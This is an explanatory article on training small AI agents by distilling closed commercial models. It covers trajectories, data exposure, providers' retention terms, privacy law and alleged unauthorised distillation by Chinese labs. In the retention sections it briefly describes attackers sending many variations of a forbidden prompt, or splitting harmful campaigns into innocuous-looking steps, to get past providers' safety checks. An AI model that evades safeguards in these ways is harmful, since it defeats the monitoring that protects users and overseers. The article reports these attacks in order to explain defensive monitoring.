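# Closed commercial models as teachers for AI agents: privacy, opacity, dependency and licensing

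## How a closed commercial model trains another agent

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Repeating this step produces answers, plans or code. An AI agent uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes such an agent as having two parts, the model and a harness, which is ordinary code that assembles the model's prompts, runs the tools and tracks the task's progress.

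The most capable agents run on very large commercial models, which are slow and costly. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) gives this as the reason for wanting small agents that perform nearly as well. A developer, the person or organisation that builds the small agent, can do this by distillation. The developer has a large model (the teacher) work through a set of tasks, then further trains a small model (the student) to reproduce what the teacher did. The teacher is often a closed model, which means that its provider, the company that runs it, sells access over the internet but keeps private both the training data and the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the training data is public.

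*Off the frontier API*, a practitioner's 2026 blog post, lists some common reasons for wanting to leave commercial models: access can vanish overnight, bills grow, and some medical or legal data cannot be sent to an outside company. The first remedy it lists is distillation. But when the teacher is a closed model, the developer must first use the provider's service heavily in order to leave it.

### What a trajectory contains

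*Off the frontier API* gives an example of training data for a one-step job. A developer sends the teacher an unlabelled invoice, and the teacher returns the vendor, date and total in a fixed format. The invoice and answer become one row, and a few thousand such rows make a dataset.

The full record of an agent's work is called a trajectory. It contains the agent's actions and the observations that come back, such as test reports, error messages and the contents of files. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, which covers research up to August 2026, describes a coding agent that has to make a software project work with a new release of a library. The agent runs the project's tests and traces a failure to a function that the new release no longer has. It swaps in the apparent replacement everywhere. One targeted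 test now passes, but the full set of tests reveals a new failure, so the agent undoes the change, writes a small wrapper that keeps the old behaviour, and reruns the tests, which pass. The trajectory includes the mistaken change and its reversal.

In symbols, a task q and a first observation o₀ lead to an action a₀, which brings back an observation o₁, and so on. At step t the agent has the history

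hₜ = (q, o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

to go on, and its next action aₜ depends on that history. Many trajectories also hold a reasoning trace, the text that the model writes before it acts. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, record every step as a thought, an action and an observation.

With the invoice, the developer knows beforehand exactly which text will go to the teacher. An agent gathers text as it works, so the developer may learn only afterwards what the teacher received, including any private information.

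### From a list of tasks to a trained student

The developer first chooses tasks, preferably ones whose answers a program can check. Kang and colleagues used 1,000 factual questions that each need two pieces of information, and 2,000 mathematics problems. For coding agents, developers often choose software bugs that come with tests, which pass only after a correct fix.

Next the developer runs the teacher, which for a closed model means making paid calls to the provider's service, usually several for each task. The harness sends the history (or as much of it as fits), gets back text that contains an action, carries out the action, adds the observation to the history and sends it again. It saves everything along the way.

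Some of the runs fail, and a student that imitates them learns their errors too. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, drew 5,000 solved and 5,000 unsolved runs from an existing set of about 25,000 coding runs, 61% of which had not solved their task. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on different selections of these runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software faults, the model solved 7.0% of the problems before training (a figure from earlier work), 28.5% after training on all 10,000 runs, and 30.9% after training on only the solved ones. Most of the gain came from imitation, and removing the unsolved runs added 2.4 percentage points. Keeping the unsolved runs but leaving their harmful steps out of the training target brought the figure to 32.2%. Slinko and colleagues used a closed model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to find those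 steps, at a cost of $660 for 5,000 runs, which shows that a closed model can serve as a judge even where it is not the teacher.

The last stage is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the student's weights so that the teacher's actions become more probable. For each trajectory, training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = − Σₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ)

Here P(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's action at step t, given the recorded history up to that point. If the student already gives that action a probability of 0.9, the step adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6, and the correction to the weights is larger. An action is usually many tokens long, so in practice the sum runs over tokens. If the trajectory includes reasoning text, the loss can cover that as well as the action. Kang and colleagues leave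 observations out of the loss, in line with earlier work, because they come from the environment and the student doesn't need to predict them. Observations remain in the history that the student receives as input.

None of this last stage requires the teacher. Once the trajectories are on disk, the developer could close the account.

A well-known weakness of plain imitation is that the student trains only on situations the teacher encountered. When the student later makes a small error, it can land in a situation that no trajectory covers, and err again. Ishmam and Marino cite the standard result that an error rate of ε per step can grow into a total error on the order of εT² over a task of T steps. In their remedy, WebKD, the student attempts the tasks by itself after a first round of imitation. The teacher then receives each failed run, identifies the first wrong step, and rewrites that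 step and every later one, using a separate call for each. Methods like this one use the teacher more during training than plain imitation does.

### Text without probabilities

A closed teacher usually returns little besides text. *SODA* (2026) says this is true in practice of GPT-5 and Claude, and *EvoOPD* (2026) says the same of GPT and Gemini. An open-weight teacher running on the developer's own machines also gives the probability of every token it might have produced.

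Suppose that at some step the teacher gives a 60% probability to searching, 35% to opening a page and 5% to everything else. A trajectory from a closed teacher may record only that it searched. If the developer has the probabilities, they can train the student to match all of them, so that it learns that opening a page is also a reasonable choice. The loss measures the gap between the two models' distributions at each position, often as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P_teacher log(P_teacher / P_student), summed over all possible tokens. In its usual form, this also requires both models to split text into the same tokens. Ishmam and Marino note that the strongest teachers for web agents usually offer neither the probabilities nor the shared tokens. Even when the probabilities are available, a developer may choose not to use them. Kang and colleagues had an open-weight teacher, Qwen2.5-32B,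 but trained only on its text.

It is hard to say how much a student loses by learning only from a teacher's text. Ishmam and Marino used GPT-5.5 as the teacher and a version of Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion weights as the student, on a benchmark of reconstructed websites. The teacher completed 70.9% of the tasks and the untrained student 1.0%. Plain imitation raised the student's score to 29.8%, and WebKD raised it to 41.1%. Some of the remaining gap must come from the student's size, and a closed teacher doesn't provide the token probabilities needed for a comparison run.

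The same experiments show that the teacher's text carries its writing style as well as its decisions. The student's success rate rose from 33.0% to 41.1% when GPT-5.5 wrote its corrections in the student's style instead of its own. The student reached only 9.7% when it imitated the teacher's actions alone, compared with 29.8% when training included the teacher's reasoning, plans and notes. A provider that hides its model's reasoning therefore withholds useful training material.

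### ConAgents, an early case

In *Learning to Use Tools via Cooperative and Interactive Agents*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe ConAgents, a system that divides tool use among three agents. One plans which tool to call, one writes the code that calls it, and one reviews their work and sends mistakes back. The system did well with OpenAI's models, but the researchers wanted it to run on open models because, they wrote, models such as GPT-4 are "often considered black boxes" with "potential privacy issues". ConAgents did not work as well with open models, and training them on GPT-4's work closed part of the gap.

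Shi and colleagues took their tasks from ToolBench, a collection of nearly 200,000. They discarded tasks that had fewer than ten candidate tools, tools that no longer worked or thin documentation, which left 2,919. Removing near-duplicates reduced these to 500. GPT-4 acted as planner, coder and reviewer. An average task took 4.6 rounds between planner and reviewer and another 5.2 between coder and reviewer, or nearly 5,000 rounds across the 500 tasks. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, on the recordings for each role. The fine-tuning was done within four hours on three graphics processors.

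Distillation raised the success rate from 49% to 53% on tasks with a film database and from 34% to 36% on tasks with the music service Spotify. Shi and colleagues call the improvement substantial, which seems generous for such small differences reported without error margins. GPT-3.5-turbo reached 79% and 71% in the same system without distillation.

The recipe only partly addresses the privacy concern. The finished Mixtral agents can run on their owner's machines without sending users' questions to OpenAI. But to train them, Shi and colleagues had to send GPT-4 the training tasks and the tool results produced during them. The exposure was probably slight in their case, because the tools came from public platforms. A hospital that used the same recipe with patient records would have to send those records to the provider to create its private agent. The recipe also did not make GPT-4, which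 Mixtral learned to imitate, any less opaque.

### Dependence in use and dependence in training

An agent depends on a closed model in use if it has to call that model to do its daily work. The developer depends on the model in training if only that model can supply the trajectories the agent is trained on. Distillation can end the dependence in use, but not the dependence in training or the data exposure that comes with it.

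In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much a student model still depends on its adviser after training. The student, again a Qwen 3.5 model with 4 billion weights, could ask a stronger DeepSeek model for advice while it practised. They treated the DeepSeek model as closed and used only its text. On 640 test tasks, the trained student scored 61.4 with the adviser and 59.8 without it, a loss of about a fortieth. Before training, removing the adviser lowered the student's score by a fifth. Another version, trained with the adviser but without the step that turns advice into independent skill, scored 62.4 with help, slightly more than the full method, and about 47.5 without it.

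Practising with a strong teacher model is therefore not enough to make a student independent of it. The developer has to train the student to work alone and test it with the teacher switched off. Even then, the student can be weaker than the teacher, which itself scored 80.7.

A developer may depend on a teacher for training longer than expected. *Off the frontier API* describes distillation as paying the teacher once, but also warns that a model usually starts to go stale when its training stops. Each time the developer retrains the model, they need a teacher that still exists and whose terms allow the use. Most commercial terms do not allow it if the student would compete with the provider.

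The exposure is just as hard to avoid. *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (2026) is about training coding agents to consult an outside model without revealing private code in their questions. A separate teacher rewrites the questions as training examples, but it must first receive the private version. The researchers therefore used synthetic "private" content in their experiments. For a truly private repository, they would run this step locally, which rules out an ordinary closed service as the teacher.

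The table below assumes a closed teacher and a student that runs on the developer's own machines.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the teacher | The tasks, tool results and earlier steps that the harness sends, and the teacher's replies | The student's weights, and what users later ask the student |
| Developer | The tasks, the recorded trajectories and the student | The teacher's weights and training data, and usually its token probabilities |
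| People whose data is in the tasks | Only what the developer or provider chooses, or has a duty, to tell them | The trajectories that contain their data, and the calls that carried it to the provider |
| Users of the student | The student's answers and any documentation that the developer publishes | The trajectories, and the teacher's identity unless the developer discloses it |

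## What the teacher's provider receives and keeps

While a closed model produces trajectories, its provider receives whatever the model's actions return, including files, screenshots, database rows and error logs. For example, a coding agent investigating why a test can't reach the database will probably open the configuration file, which may contain the database password. If it does, the provider receives the password even though nobody put it in a prompt.

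### How one password goes out 27 times

The harness usually resends the whole history with each request, because the model has no memory of earlier ones. If each turn adds d tokens, the kth request carries kd tokens, and a run of n requests sends

d(1 + 2 + … + n) = d · n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. Take 2,000 runs of 30 requests, with each turn adding 1,500 tokens. One run holds 45,000 distinct tokens but sends 697,500. All the runs together hold 90 million distinct tokens and transmit about 1.4 billion, or 15.5 times as many. If the agent reads the password after the third request, the password goes out with the fourth request and every later one, 27 in all.

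The provider learns the password from the first copy. The other 26 add no new information, but they affect what the provider may keep. If a safety system flags the 28th request because the agent has started probing a network port, that request contains everything the agent had read up to then, including files unrelated to the port. Providers often store flagged material far longer than the rest. A developer who notices the leak can make all 27 copies useless by changing the password, but no one can change a patient's diagnosis after it leaks.

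The harness can drop or summarise old tool results before it sends the next request, but the teacher may then lose a detail it needs. The provider can also hold the history on its own servers, so that the harness sends only what is new. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers this through message threads, a feature that keeps the conversation in memory for up to an hour after its last use. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the feature isn't covered by zero data retention, the contract term under which a provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after answering. The service rejects some thread requests from customers on that term, who have to send the full conversation instead.

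### What current terms allow

OpenAI has not trained on data from its paid developer service since March 2023 unless the customer opted in. It keeps logs to monitor abuse, and these can contain prompts and answers. It keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. One of its main interfaces also stores responses for at least 30 days by default. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which OpenAI grants case by case.

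Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the contract. It can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, with advance written notice. It may then store the customer's content in encrypted logs that staff can read only if the law requires it. Alternatively, it may let staff read whatever its classifiers flag, but only to investigate or prevent severe risks.

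Anthropic's documents don't quite agree on how long it keeps customers' data. *How long do you store my organization's data?* commits the company to deleting inputs and outputs from its developer service within 30 days. Its current technical documentation says that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. Both make an exception for flagged conversations, which Anthropic may keep for up to two years even when the customer has zero retention, and it may keep the classifier's scores for seven years.

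Google has allowed authorised employees to assess flagged prompts on Vertex AI, its cloud service for models, and has let customers ask to opt out of the logging. On its free tier, Google may use prompts and answers to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* gives free users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom the more protective data terms of the paid service.

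A developer who records trajectories through a personal subscription, perhaps because it is cheaper, does not get the no-training promise that comes with the commercial service. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on chats and coding sessions unless the user opted out.

Zero data retention concerns storage only. The provider's machines still process every token in readable form, and automated safety checks still run on each request. It also leaves out many of the features that make it easy to run agents in bulk:

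| Feature | How long Anthropic keeps the content | How long OpenAI keeps the content |
|---|---|---|
| Batch jobs, which process many requests together | 29 days | Until the customer deletes it |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Agents that run on the provider's servers | Until the customer deletes the transcripts | Until the customer deletes it |
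| Code that runs on the provider's servers | Up to 30 days | Until the container that runs the code expires or the customer deletes it |

Anthropic usually lets zero-retention customers use these features, but it stores the data under each feature's ordinary rule. A team could sign a zero-retention contract, generate its trajectories through uploaded files and hosted code, and only later find that the contract covered very little of the work.

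### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its restricted Mythos model with added safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic or the cloud company hosting a model of this class would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform, even for customers who had negotiated zero retention. Consumer plans already involved storage, so the new rule mattered most to businesses with the strictest privacy terms.

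In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), the research firm Forrester told its clients that the rule voided their zero-retention agreements for this traffic and allowed no opt-out. In practice, Anthropic made customers give up the protection themselves. An administrator had to turn on storage for a separate workspace and accept supplementary terms, as Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* describes. Until then, the service refused requests to the model. Other workspaces kept zero retention but could use only older models.

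Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In one, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also consist of steps that each look harmless. A check that reads each request and immediately discards it can't connect them. To limit the intrusion, Anthropic barred its staff from reading stored conversations by default, allowed a small group of approved reviewers to open them in cases such as a safety flag, and recorded each access in a log that the reviewers couldn't alter.

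This is a good argument for keeping some record for some time, but it doesn't establish that the record should last 30 days or that the provider should hold it. Anthropic never argued for that number, as Help Net Security pointed out in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

Customers objected almost at once. On 10 June Babu, writing for Reuters, relayed a report by *The Verge* that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, Microsoft worried that flagged material might expose customer data and company secrets to a rival during an investigation. To take on Anthropic as a company that stores their data, banks, hospitals and law firms had to notify their own customers and rewrite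 contracts. Many also work under rules about who may read privileged legal papers or reports on drug safety, and Anthropic's reviewers were not among the permitted readers.

In August, OpenAI announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would continue to offer zero retention for its frontier models, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated checks look for patterns across related requests, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or in OpenAI's storage under keys that the customer controls. OpenAI still receives a signal giving the type of suspected activity, and can use it to act against the account. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compares this approach with Anthropic's logging requirement.

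Anthropic changed course about two weeks later, which *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) called a reversal after customer pushback. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design worked out with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. The record of activity can be stored in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems read a rolling window of it and send any warning to the customer, whose staff then investigate. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long the window is, so it is hard to judge what an attacker could hide by working slowly.

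The system entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the warnings contain neither prompts nor responses, and that no one at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the stored conversations. Anthropic calls the arrangement zero data retention, which accurately describes what Anthropic stores. But the customer now has to protect a full copy of the traffic, which did not exist under the old term.

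The 30-day rule remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies it to all six models of this class, up to Claude Fable 5.2, which joined the list in November 2026. Eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal applications until they move to the new system. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers. A small company that uses Fable 5.2 as a teacher on ordinary terms should therefore expect Anthropic to keep a copy of every trajectory for 30 days.

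### When a court wants the logs

A court can order a provider to keep data it has promised to delete. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York, and they wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even where users had asked for deletion or privacy law required it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

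The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and the developer service. If a developer used GPT-4 as a teacher on ordinary terms in the summer of 2025, OpenAI would have held its material well past the usual 30 days because of a lawsuit the developer had no part in. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. Developers with zero retention were also exempt, since OpenAI stored no logs for them.

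OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already preserved. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from consumer accounts, after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case, but Stein also upheld this order, on 5 January 2026. The sample contained no traffic from the developer service, so it shouldn't include trajectories that developers recorded there.

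OpenAI again keeps abuse logs from its developer service for at most 30 days unless the law requires longer storage, so another court could order it to keep them longer. Zero retention gave the best protection in 2025 because the data was already gone when someone asked for it.

### Controllers, processors and transfers abroad

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If an insurer runs its claims files through a closed teacher to train its own claims agent, the insurer is the controller and the provider is normally its processor.

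Most of the duties fall on the insurer. It needs a legal basis for the processing. Its customers gave their details to have claims paid, so it must show that training an agent is compatible with that purpose or find a separate basis for it. It may use only the data the task requires, which is difficult when the harness resends everything the agent has read. It must tell people what kinds of companies receive their data and, where the risk is high, write an impact assessment before processing starts. Article 28 of the GDPR also requires a contract under which the provider acts only on documented instructions, keeps the data secure, brings in further processors only with authorisation, and deletes or returns the data when the service ends.

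When a software firm does the training for the insurer, it is a processor and needs the insurer's authorisation before it passes the files to a model provider. If the firm decides to use the same files to train an agent that it will sell to others, the law treats it as a controller for that use, with all of a controller's duties, because the purpose is its own.

Under the same rule, a provider that keeps safety logs of a customer's content to catch misuse across its whole service looks, to some extent, as if it is deciding on a purpose of its own. Providers can reply that monitoring is part of the service and that the customer agreed to it. That agreement may not settle the matter, because European regulators look at who actually makes the decisions rather than at the label in the contract. But Willing goes too far in suggesting that a provider violates the GDPR by storing proprietary data.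 The GDPR protects personal data, not trade secrets, and it doesn't prohibit 30 days of storage as such. It requires a reason for the storage period and a role for each party that fits the facts.

Sending personal data from the EU to a provider in the United States also needs its own legal ground. One ground is the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, a 2023 European Commission decision covering American companies that certify their compliance. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 against a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who appealed. Other companies mostly rely on standard contract clauses. Since the *Schrems II* judgment of 2020, the sender must also check that the receiving country's law doesn't undermine those clauses.

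Processing inside Europe avoids part of this problem. OpenAI will store content and run its models in the European Economic Area and Switzerland for eligible customers, and it charges 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026. In its British region, it promises local storage but not local processing. In either case, account details and usage statistics may leave the region, and an American company remains subject to American courts even if its data centre is in Europe.

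### What the usual precautions leave behind

The least disruptive precaution is to use the same teacher through a cloud company that already holds the developer's data. The trajectories are just as good for training because the model is the same. In February 2025, a Microsoft moderator wrote in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025) that Azure kept prompts to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days, where OpenAI couldn't see them. But Microsoft still received everything the agent read.

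It is also easy to mistake which company receives the data. *The Fable 5 Shutdown*, by privacypointers, repeated reports that Fable 5 data would leave Amazon's systems for Anthropic's. Under Anthropic's policy, Amazon keeps the stored data of Amazon Bedrock customers. Anthropic itself handles stored data for customers of Claude Platform on AWS, a different product with a similar name, which may explain the confusion. Anthropic is also the processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry.

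Developers can try to remove sensitive data before anything is sent to the provider. A filter between the tools and the harness replaces names, account numbers and passwords with placeholders. In April 2026 OpenAI released such a filter as an open-weight model, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) described as a tool for cleaning text, including training data. Developers can run it locally, which is essential because a filter on someone else's server would receive the data it is supposed to hide.

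If each of the 2,000 runs in the example turns up ten sensitive items, a filter that catches 99% of them will still miss 200. It will usually miss the same item again in every later request, because the text hasn't changed. A text filter also can't remove names from a screenshot, and it won't remove private source code unless the developer treats the code itself as sensitive.

People can also be identified without their names. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 posts by real Reddit users and asked it to infer personal details such as location and income. Its first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and running the posts through an anonymisation tool beforehand did not reliably prevent such guesses. A long trajectory about one customer's dispute, with dates, places and amounts, offers similar clues. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v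 SRB* that data with the names replaced may cease to be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone, but remains personal for the sender, who holds the key.

Redaction can also make the trajectories less useful. The filter has to give the same customer the same placeholder throughout a run, or the teacher can't tell which customer is which. When the teacher writes an email to a placeholder, the harness must restore the real address before sending it. If the saved trajectories keep the placeholders, the student trains on text unlike anything it will see in use, but restoring the real names puts the personal data back in the training set. Replacing each name with a realistic invented one is probably the best compromise, although an invented postcode or birth date can change the right answer to a task.

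Some developers go further and invent all the records. This protects real people as long as the generator doesn't work from real records, because it may reproduce a rare case it has seen. If a closed model writes lookalike records from real examples, the provider still receives those examples. Invented records also tend to be tidier than real files, which have duplicate customers, half-finished forms and notes in the wrong field. An agent trained on invented records may never have had to deal with these problems. *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* used invented secrets for good reason, but its results can't show how the method handles real secrets in the odd places where programmers leave them.

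A simulated environment replaces the whole workplace. In *Distill Until Divergence*, Huang and Zhu (2026) trained small Qwen models in WebShop, an imitation online shop, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Their version with 7 billion weights succeeded in 85.8% of 500 shopping tasks and 97.0% of 134 household tasks. So agents can learn long tasks without opening anyone's files, and Ishmam and Marino's reconstructed websites offer the same protection when the teacher is a closed model. But Huang and Zhu tested their agents in the same simulators they had trained them in, so a hospital can't tell from their scores how much worse an agent would perform on moving from an imitation records system to its own. The hospital would have to test the agent on real records, which it could do on its own machines. If the agent did badly, the obvious next step would be to train it on real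 cases, which would again expose records to the teacher's provider unless the hospital could run the teacher itself.

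## Other people's data in the training set

Other people's personal data can get into a student model in two ways. The developer may train it on conversations that real users had with a model, or the teacher may repeat personal data from its own training set while working on a task, and the student then learns it from the trajectory. Excluding users' conversations prevents the first, but the second can happen even when every task is invented.

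### Users' conversations as training material

Developers value real conversations because people ask for things researchers wouldn't think to make up. Training on them began fairly openly. In 2023, university researchers trained Vicuna, an early open chat model, on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a sharing site. Wenting Zhao and colleagues later built WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations, by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to release their chats.

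A user can consent only to the use of their own data. Someone who pastes in a letter for translation may also share the writer's name and address. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI companies of unauthorised distillation, meaning distillation that breaks the provider's terms. It alleged that three of them, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, had fed their own users' conversations to Claude and trained on its replies.

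Moonshot makes the Kimi models. According to Anthropic, it forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. It also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models.

One of these users, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person to find out whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from an archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another user, an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company, gave Kimi source code and working login credentials from several Chinese companies. Unlike the engineer, who chose to use an AI service, the person under surveillance had no dealings with either Moonshot or Anthropic.

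DeepSeek allegedly did much the same with a narrower group, picking out requests that arrived through other companies' coding tools, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and relaying some of them to Claude. Anthropic describes three cases. An employee of a Chinese technology company exposed the specifications, organisation and strategy of its main AI programme. Someone working with data from an agency linked to the Russian defence ministry exposed credentials for a government database. Engineers working for a Chinese police force exposed a case-management system that could use a national identity number to check a person's movements against police records.

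As far as Anthropic could tell, Xiaomi's users got their answers from Xiaomi's own MiMo models. Xiaomi saved the sessions and then replayed them to Claude, in more than 400,000 requests over 20 days in March and April 2026. The requests contained names, contact details, company data and other sensitive material from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Many of the users had reached MiMo through routing services, which pass requests to many models and are popular in Europe and the United States. Anthropic had no indication that Americans' data was exposed.

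Xiaomi used Claude to answer the old questions, reconstruct programmers' working environments from the transcripts, turn long conversations into cleaner ones, and write both sides of new conversations. Such processing could remove a user's name from the training set but leave in the structure of their private project.

A user's data could also have passed through companies the user didn't know about. If a programmer in Lyon tried MiMo through a routing service, a file from their project could have gone through that service, Xiaomi, a proxy reseller (an intermediary that sells access to a closed model through accounts it controls) and Anthropic. Each could have kept a copy, and the programmer would have known about at most two of them.

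### Transcripts for sale

A developer can also buy conversations. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought transcripts of users' conversations with Claude from data vendors and trained on them. The users had reached Claude through third-party applications or routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them. Some proxy resellers also log and sell conversations without their customers' knowledge or consent.

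Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, explains why resellers have so many logs to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI don't serve mainland China, so an industry of resellers supplies professors, students, programmers and hobbyists there. Customers can pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. The resellers afford this partly by collecting free sign-up credits in bulk, splitting one subscription among several people, and selling the logs to model makers. Uren published the article two months before Anthropic's report and drew on a separate profile of the market by Zilan Qian for the newsletter ChinaTalk, so it gives some independent support for reports of the trade in general, but not for the claim about SenseTime.

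The same resellers sometimes charge for a leading model and secretly send the request to a cheaper one, so a developer who buys their logs can't be sure which model wrote the answers, let alone whether the users agreed to the sale. Users can't ask a company to delete a conversation if they don't know the company has it.

MiniMax may have become a reseller itself. Through a shell company, it ran a service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax set up the service to collect users' exchanges, which is a reasonable guess. Profit from reselling is another possible motive, but it wouldn't explain why MiniMax left out its own models.

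### How much of this is established

Anthropic could describe the cameras and the police system because it had received and examined the material. Its investigators were also readers the users had not expected. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

Anthropic saw the requests directly, but it had to infer who sent them and what happened to Claude's answers afterwards. It says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. What happened to the answers is harder for a provider to see, but SenseTime gave Anthropic more evidence by using Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. The claim about Xiaomi's motive is weaker. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to collect conversations, and its main evidence is that most of the replaying began as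 the trial was ending.

The report is also inconsistent about consent, the most important point for privacy. Its general account says that labs rerouted requests without users' knowledge or permission. But in the section on Moonshot, Anthropic writes, "We do not know if Moonshot notified their customers". On DeepSeek, it first states as fact that the company relayed exchanges without informing customers, then says that customers were "likely" unaware. A company seems unlikely to advertise that a competitor was answering its customers' questions, but the shifting wording suggests that Anthropic inferred some of this and did not observe it.

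Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the allegations, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours, according to 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, a Taiwanese news report. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported that China's internet regulator is investigating both companies over the user data. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, noted on 22 September that neither company had commented publicly and that the regulator had not decided on any penalty. The investigation shows that Chinese officials took the allegations seriously, but it doesn't corroborate them, because the regulator chose these two companies because of the examples in Anthropic's report.

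In July, outside researchers disputed an earlier American accusation that Moonshot had distilled US models, pointing to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). That dispute was about the origin of Kimi's abilities, not users' data.

虎嗅网's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, makes a more useful criticism. It mostly attacks the political judgement of China's AI founders, but it also accuses Anthropic of using the phrase "distillation attack" for three different charges: breach of contract, fake accounts and the undisclosed forwarding of users' requests. The essay is right to separate them, because forwarding a customer's files to another company without telling the customer would be a privacy problem even if the accounts were genuine and nobody trained on the result. The essay doesn't defend the forwarding,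 and it advises companies that distil to use prepared questions and keep real users' data entirely separate.

### Which privacy duties apply

Anthropic calls the practices "likely inconsistent with privacy laws" without naming a law. The GDPR applies to a company outside Europe if it offers its service to people there, so Xiaomi's European users are probably the clearest case. As the controller, Xiaomi would have had to tell them who would receive their data and have a legal basis for training on it. The GDPR also requires a controller to have a contract with its processor, and Xiaomi could hardly have had one with Anthropic while sending it requests through accounts that concealed Xiaomi's identity.

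A free trial might have come with terms that allowed Xiaomi to train on the conversations. Such terms would help justify the training, but they would not by themselves permit sending the conversations to a competitor in another country.

Chinese law has similar rules. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a company generally must name the recipient and get separate consent before it sends personal data abroad or passes it to another company that will decide how to use it. Since 2024 China has exempted many small transfers from the formal export procedures, but not from the duty to inform people. Data that the authorities classify as important needs an official security assessment before it leaves the country, and footage from cameras outside military sites could well qualify.

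Under the GDPR, a company that obtains personal data from someone other than the person concerned must normally inform that person, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This applies to a developer that buys transcripts, and may also apply to Anthropic, which now holds data about people it has no relationship with and may be unable to reach.

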